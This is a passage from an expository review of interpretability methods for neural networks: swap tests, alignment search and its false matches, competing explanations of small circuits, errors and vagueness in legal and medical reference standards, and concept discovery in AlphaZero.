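With four kinds of organism, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of base and source. A network with separate activations for shape and oxygen scores 16/16. But if the researcher pairs "oxygen" with an activation that has no effect, the score is 12/16, or 75%, because only four of the 16 swaps should change the answer. A neuron that counts how many conditions hold also scores 75% if the output depends only on that neuron, because swapping it replaces the base's answer with the source's. A score of 75% is therefore no evidence that the network represents oxygen separately, and any published score needs a baseline of this kind beside it.

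Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers, the sum and the difference of shape and oxygen (each 0 or 1). The rod that tolerates oxygen (shape 1, oxygen 0) gives (1, 1), and the round anaerobic organism (shape 0, oxygen 1) gives (1, −1). The oxygen value is half the sum minus half the difference. The researcher can convert both pairs into shape and oxygen, swap the oxygen values, and convert back. The rod's pair becomes (2, 0), so a network that answers "yes" at a sum of 2 now answers "yes" for the rod. *Distributed alignment search* learns such conversions by adjusting a rotation of the activations until swaps have the effect that the program predicts.

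*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". The obvious program checks whether the first two objects are the same, whether the last two are, and whether these two results agree. No groups of neurons corresponded to the first two checks, but rotating a layer's activations revealed them.

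To locate each variable, a researcher needs more than agreement between the outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that each variable must also have its own block of the network, with no overlap.

### Right answers by an unexpected route

The 2-SAT problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition has the form "this or that", such as "x is true or y is false". A textbook algorithm turns the conditions into implications. For example, "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true. The list is contradictory exactly when chains of implications lead from some variable being true to the same variable being false, and back again. A computer can follow such chains quickly even with thousands of variables.

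For *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on lists of ten conditions with up to five variables. It was right on 99.76% of new lists. Its first layer combines the two halves of each condition, and its second layer collects the results. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that the network then goes through the possible combinations of true and false. This is feasible for five variables, which have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but fifty variables would have about 10¹⁵. Someone who took the textbook algorithm as the reference would have searched the network for chains of implications and probably not found them, even though its answers were almost always right. Checking only the answers would not have revealed that the network's method becomes infeasible with more variables.

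Palumbo and colleagues also propose standards for accepting such an account. Each step of the proposed algorithm should reproduce the corresponding step of the network, and so should the whole sequence of steps up to that point. The network's final answer should stay the same when a researcher replaces the network's own results with the algorithm's, both for single steps and for whole sequences. Testing sequences matters because errors add up. If two steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, each is right 95% of the time, but the two together are right only 90% of the time.

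By these standards, a well-known analysis of modular addition had a gap. Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, who also studied Othello-GPT, worked out with other colleagues how a small transformer does it. According to Palumbo and colleagues, they tested the single steps but not the sequences. The method, now known as the *clock* algorithm, has three steps, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises:

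1. Turn each number into an angle. On a dial with 12 hours, 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°.
2. Add the angles, using the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and its counterpart for the sine. This gives 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. For each possible answer, turn back by that answer's angle. Only the correct answer, 2, leads back to zero, so it gets the highest score.

Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports a second solution that networks find, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. All pairs with the sum 2 have their midpoint on this one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer, like a cut through a pizza. The method fails for numbers on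 opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. This may be why networks often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel. In experiments that varied width and attention strength, networks switched abruptly between the clock and pizza methods.

The clock and pizza methods may be less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Similarly, one cluster of neurons may respond to roughly every fourth number, and several clusters with different spacings together single out the answer. Clock and pizza networks therefore match at this level of description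 but not in their individual steps, so a researcher has to choose a level before asking whether a network matches a reference.

Researchers also revised their account of how networks multiply elements of a *group*. Multiplying two shuffles of five cards, for example, means carrying out one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks represent each shuffle by a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles of five and six items and proposed a different algorithm, based on sets such as "all shuffles that put the first card third". Both accounts used evidence from inside the networks, not only their outputs.

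Language models may not use the clock method even for cyclic concepts such as months, where it seems most natural. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama handles these concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. A network may also have no single algorithm, as the many local rules in Othello-GPT suggest. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network's competence is often spread over fragments that each work only locally.

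### How many explanations fit one small network?

In these cases, researchers looked for one algorithm and found it, or thought they had. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests leave only one candidate algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. Different formulas compute this function, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough that they could search possible explanations systematically.

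One search found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. On average, a circuit's neurons could be assigned logical operations in 535.8 ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. A second search started from two candidate formulas and found 159 ways to pair a formula with neurons that pass the swap test perfectly, including some for each formula.

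The 159 pairings are the more serious problem for interpretability because they passed a stricter test. The 45,543 explanations only had to fit the activations that the circuits produce on ordinary inputs, whereas the pairings also had to predict the effect of every swap. More than one pairing may be correct, since a network can contain the same step twice or run two methods side by side, as the networks with several pizzas do. But the score gives no reason to prefer one pairing over another, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest does not resolve the ambiguity either.

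When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one pairing. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that the problem arises partly because a single exclusive-or is such a simple task. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

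They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well. But someone who wants to know whether a network reaches its decisions by following the steps in a particular law or textbook needs a test that a network using other steps would fail.

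### Pairings that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues paired variables with groups of neurons. Transforming the activations first, as distributed alignment search does, can reveal variables spread over many neurons, but it also makes false matches more likely.

Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the task with two pairs of objects. One part of their circuit computes whether the first two objects are the same. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part computes whether the last two are the same, but this follows from the other two results. For example, if the first two are the same and the final answer is "yes", the last two must be the same too. A researcher can therefore define the missing variable as a comparison of the two parts, and set it by changing the final answer to fit. The circuit then passes every swap test for a program that checks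 whether the last two objects are the same, even though the circuit never does this as a separate step.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If there is no limit on the conversion, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Because the activations then identify the input, the conversion, rather than the network, can in effect look up what the algorithm would do and write in activations that make the network produce that output.

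They also showed that a computer can learn such conversions. They tested this on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible conversion, Pythia language models scored 100% on the swap test before any training. Their weights were still random and they could not do the task, so the match is not evidence that they contained an algorithm for it.

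The conversion can also change conclusions about where a variable is. In small networks trained on the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the program well in early layers but much worse in the third. This difference disappeared with flexible conversions.

### Limiting the pairing

One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear conversions. These plausibly find what a network uses, since later layers can easily read information in linear form. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear scores rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible conversion scored nearly 100% throughout. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear conversion may learn part of the task by itself. Linear conversions also miss the same information that linear probes miss.

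*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later found that linear conversions can produce false matches. It starts with an absurd grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). No competent English model follows this rule. But a model's activations may well record the subject's gender, and they must contain something that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear conversion can connect the two, which makes the model appear to follow the rule.

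Suppose that one activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman and has no effect on the verb. Another is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. The base sentence has a man and the source sentence has a woman, and both have a singular verb, with activations (−1, −1) and (1, −1). If the program's variable is paired with the diagonal between the two activations, swapping along that diagonal moves the base to (0, 0). The difference in gender has then moved the verb to the border between singular and plural. If the conversion can also stretch the axes, it can move the base to (1, 1), which makes the verb plural. In the swap test, gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never connects them.

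In the language model Pythia-1b, a conversion of this kind made gender control the verb. A more worrying case involves a rule that researchers had seriously proposed, that models add by carrying digits as people do. In 27 + 64, this means carrying a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this, replacing that one with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations could not produce this change reliably, but rotations with a little stretching in two dimensions could.

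Sutter and colleagues then examined the two-dimensional plane that the conversion had found. One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. In a genuine case, subject-verb number agreement, the two directions could coincide. Removing the plane from the model's activations lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The slight drop may mean that the plane has a small role, and another part of the network may have compensated for its removal, but addition clearly does not depend on it. The model may represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

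### Testing a match on new inputs

A conversion that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs outside the table. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues also tested the learned conversion on names it had not been trained on, and it scored low. If it had found a real variable for the order of the names, it should have worked just as well on new names.

Geiger and colleagues make such predictions central to their reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some conversion can match to it, because the match lets someone control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. If a child solves the task with two pairs by comparing relations, we can predict that the child should also cope when arrows replace the faces in the pictures. We could not predict this from a list of memorised pictures. Geiger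 and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear conversions helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

Testing on new inputs does not expose every false match. The carry conversion passed when tested on additions that Sutter and colleagues had held back from its training, and only the shape of the plane and the removal test showed that the match was false. Removal tests can also reject a true match, because backup routes in the network can make up for the part removed.

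A researcher may already have used every case in a small reference, leaving no new inputs for testing. The tort rule has only 1,024 cases, but these form more than a million pairs of base and source, so a researcher could fit the conversion on swaps between some of the cases and test it on swaps between the others. The four kinds of bacteria form only 16 pairs, which a flexible conversion could memorise.

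## What happens when the reference is wrong, disputed or lacks the network's concepts?

All of these tests treat the reference as correct. That is safe with an endgame table, but legal models, medical rules and catalogues contain mistakes, so when a network's answer differs from the reference, the network's answer may be right.

### How reference errors distort a score

Suppose a reference has the wrong answer to 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A network that answers every question correctly agrees with the reference on 950 and scores 95%, while a network that repeats the 50 errors and gets the rest right scores 100%.

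A third network copies the 50 errors and makes 30 more mistakes of its own. It is right only 920 times but agrees with the reference 970 times, so its 97% beats the perfect network's 95%. For yes-or-no questions in general,

score = true accuracy − share of reference errors + 2 × share of errors copied.

For the third network, this gives 92% − 5% + 2 × 5% = 97%. The reference's error rate lowers every network's score equally, so only copied errors can change the ranking. Random errors have little effect, because they have no pattern that a network could learn and repeat on new cases. A systematic error, such as a wrong age threshold, is as easy to learn as the correct rule, and a network trained on labels from the same source will probably learn it.

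Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found errors of this kind in two datasets of European Court of Human Rights cases. In the training part of a 2021 dataset, 36 of the 762 cases labelled "no violation" (about 5%) should not have had that label. In a 2019 dataset, the same was true of 2,897 of 3,549 (82%). Most of these were complaints that the Court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. The test part had the same problem, so a network could have scored well on it by learning to recognise inadmissible complaints.

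Experts can save time by rechecking only the cases where a network and the reference disagree, but they will miss errors the network copied from the reference. If they did this for the third network, they would confirm its 30 mistakes and leave its score at 97%. If they also rechecked the perfect network's disagreements, they would find the 50 reference errors, and the third network's score would drop to 92%. To find errors that every network copied, they would also have to check a sample of the cases where all the networks and the reference agree.

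### Vague words in the law

A legal reference can be disputed without containing a mistake, because legal concepts have open texture. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Two networks could agree on every clear case and differ on bicycles, and a reference that marked one of them wrong would only reflect its author's opinion.

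A reference program can leave vague terms undecided. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated most of a 1981 law on British citizenship into rules that a computer can apply. Most conditions are concrete, such as where and when somebody was born. For vague ones, such as "good character", the program assumes that the condition holds and includes the assumption in its answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A researcher could stipulate that every applicant is of good character and use the program to test a network on the concrete conditions, but not on good character itself.

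Sergot and colleagues also considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases. Such rules can go out of date, as medical rules do. Hanson (2025), in *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill*, a letter from a Home Office minister, confirmed that the Act still does not define good character and that ministers can change the guidance on it without asking Parliament. Consider a refugee who entered the country illegally twelve years ago:

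- Under the guidance in force until February 2025, illegal entry more than ten years earlier was no ground for refusal, according to Clarkslegal's *Changes in good character policy for citizenship applications will affect many migrants*.
- From 10 February 2025, the Home Office would normally refuse such an applicant however long ago the entry was, as the immigration news site EIN reported.
- By June 2026, the Home Office had dropped this policy after a legal challenge, according to Barrett (2026), in *Labour secretly drops ban on small-boat migrants and other illegal immigrants*, a Daily Mail report. Refugees could succeed if they said that arriving without permission was outside their control.

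A network trained on decisions from one of these periods would seem to make mistakes when checked against the guidance from another.

### One clause, two valid models

Turning a law into rules also involves choices that the text does not settle. The nationality act treats an abandoned newborn found in the UK as if born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. Sergot and colleagues note that the child should therefore count as a citizen from birth. But the date of birth may be unknown, so their program uses the date the child was found. A network that answered "from birth" would follow the act more closely than the reference program does.

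Van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging (2025), in *When Legal Articles Resist Formalisation*, worked with a legal expert to turn articles of the Japanese Civil Code into trees of yes-or-no factors. Some articles were fairly easy to convert, such as one saying that a person who steps in to save someone else from imminent danger is not liable for the resulting damage unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. An article on lending things free of charge was harder. Its tree determines whether such a loan is effective, but it cannot answer bar exam questions about other aspects of the article, such as whether the contract has to be in writing. Answering legal questions also usually takes several articles.

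A single sentence can even have two equally good models. Van Leeuwen and colleagues give an example adapted from Polish criminal law, which punishes anyone who drives "under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat". The threat may be required of every intoxicated driver, or only of those who took substances other than alcohol:

1. (alcohol or substances) and threat
2. alcohol or (substances and threat)

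Three yes-or-no facts give eight kinds of driver, and the readings differ on two of them. In both, the driver has drunk alcohol but poses no threat. A network that has learned the second reading perfectly would therefore score 75% against the first. On a dedicated test in which every driver has drunk alcohol and half pose a threat, it would score 50%, the same as a network that ignores threats. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to formalise the sentence, it produced the first reading all ten times, so a reference generated this way would hide the ambiguity.

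### Legal experts and extracted passages

Researchers can ask lawyers whether a network's reasons are good instead of using formal rules. Namazov and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a case's text whether the Court found a violation. They then extracted the passages behind its predictions with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC blanks out as much of the text as it can while preserving the prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and selects the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

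MaRC's passages were faithful to the network by the usual measures. They scored 0.61 on *sufficiency*, which is how well the passages alone preserve the network's confidence, and 0.78 on *comprehensiveness*, which is how much its confidence drops without them. Random passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The expert judged that the passages neither supported the finding nor were enough to reach it in seven of the ten cases for MaRC and nine for ISR.

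Namazov and colleagues conclude that the network lacks genuine legal grounds for its predictions. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because many of the passages were fragments like "agreement . 7 . on", which no lawyer could assess. The expert also noticed that the methods sometimes cut off important words just before or after a passage. The network may have relied on the wrong facts, or it may have relied on the right ones and the methods extracted them badly. Showing the expert the whole sentence around each fragment would help determine which happened.

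The reference also rests on one person's judgement of ten cases. Four legal experts had written the instructions by going through twelve other decisions in several rounds, resolving their disagreements and defining more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

### Experts may not follow the rules they state

These lawyers evidently could not fully define "support" in advance, although they assess arguments all the time. Builders of expert systems met this problem early. Sergot and colleagues write that the knowledge in a classical expert system has to be drawn from an expert's subconscious, and they quote a description of this step as "the critical bottleneck". They largely avoided this problem because the nationality law was already written down.

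If experts leave out part of what they do, a reference built from their rules will penalise a network for learning it. Suppose a rule stated by physicians agrees with 90 of their 100 diagnoses. A network that reproduces all 100 diagnoses scores only 90% against the rule. In the other ten cases, the physicians may have applied an exception they forgot to mention or made a mistake. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar problem, since most mixed probability with harms and benefits.

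A researcher should check the stated rule against the experts' decisions before using it to grade a network. If the two differ, the rule is the better reference for testing whether the network follows official policy, and the decisions are better for testing whether it has learned what experts do.

### Chess ideas that had no name

A reference can also be correct and undisputed but lack the concepts that a network uses. In Othello, linear probes failed with the labels "black" and "white" but succeeded with "mine" and "yours", which are concepts people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that people did not have.

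They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured and compared it with worse lines. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations, with few non-zero weights, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the better line and *z*⁻ₜ for those along a worse one. Suppose that a layer has two numbers, which are (2, 5) and then (3, 1) along the better line, and (1, 4) and then (1, 6) along the worse one. The first number is higher on the better line at both steps, so it is a candidate for a concept behind the plan. The second is higher only at the first step.

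Two filters removed most candidate concepts. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. The researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, they trained the earlier version on some of the illustrating positions and tested it on others, where it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

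The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The measure is indirect, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass as new.

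Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

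In total, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With these counts, it must be at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation, so the result is less certain than they report.

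The experiment also lacked a control group that studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The network itself was the reference, because a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. An equally good alternative would have counted as a failure.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which worked only because of that weakness.

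A test built from human terms could not have found this concept, because a probe needs labelled positions and nobody had a definition to label them by. Schut and colleagues related the concept to two known ones, space and recapturing pieces. A probe for space might therefore have partly detected it, and a researcher would probably have concluded that AlphaZero represents space imperfectly. AlphaZero's plan also combined familiar ideas in a new way, so a list of human terms can include all of those ideas without including the plan.

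### What the repairs cost

Researchers can avoid errors and disputes by choosing domains defined by their rules, such as Othello or an invented welfare benefit. The answers are then right by definition, but the results may not carry over to real law or medicine. The reference can also still lack the network's concepts. For example, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, but they contain none of the strategic ideas that AlphaZero discovered.

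Where the answers depend on judgement, several experts can label the same cases independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two lawyers agree on 80 of 100 cases and each answers "yes" in 70. They would agree by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, so Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. If a network disagrees with one lawyer about as often as the other lawyer does, its disagreements are not clearly mistakes. But even when experts agree, they can all be wrong. Dropping the cases they dispute makes the test easier, so it is better to report those cases separately.

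Expert labels are also expensive. Namazov and colleagues spent thousands of euros on an expert study of only ten cases. They tried language models as cheaper judges, but the best agreement with the expert was κ = 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

When the reference lacks the network's concepts, researchers can run a method that needs no labels alongside it. In their study of AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues probed for human concepts and also split the activations into additive parts without using labels. They found several parts that people could interpret. The rest, like the protein features that match no catalogue entry, may be new concepts or noise, and finding out which can take a lot of work. Schut and colleagues needed a second network to learn each concept and world champions to work through 36 to 48 hard puzzles each, and they still could not say exactly what the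 concepts were.
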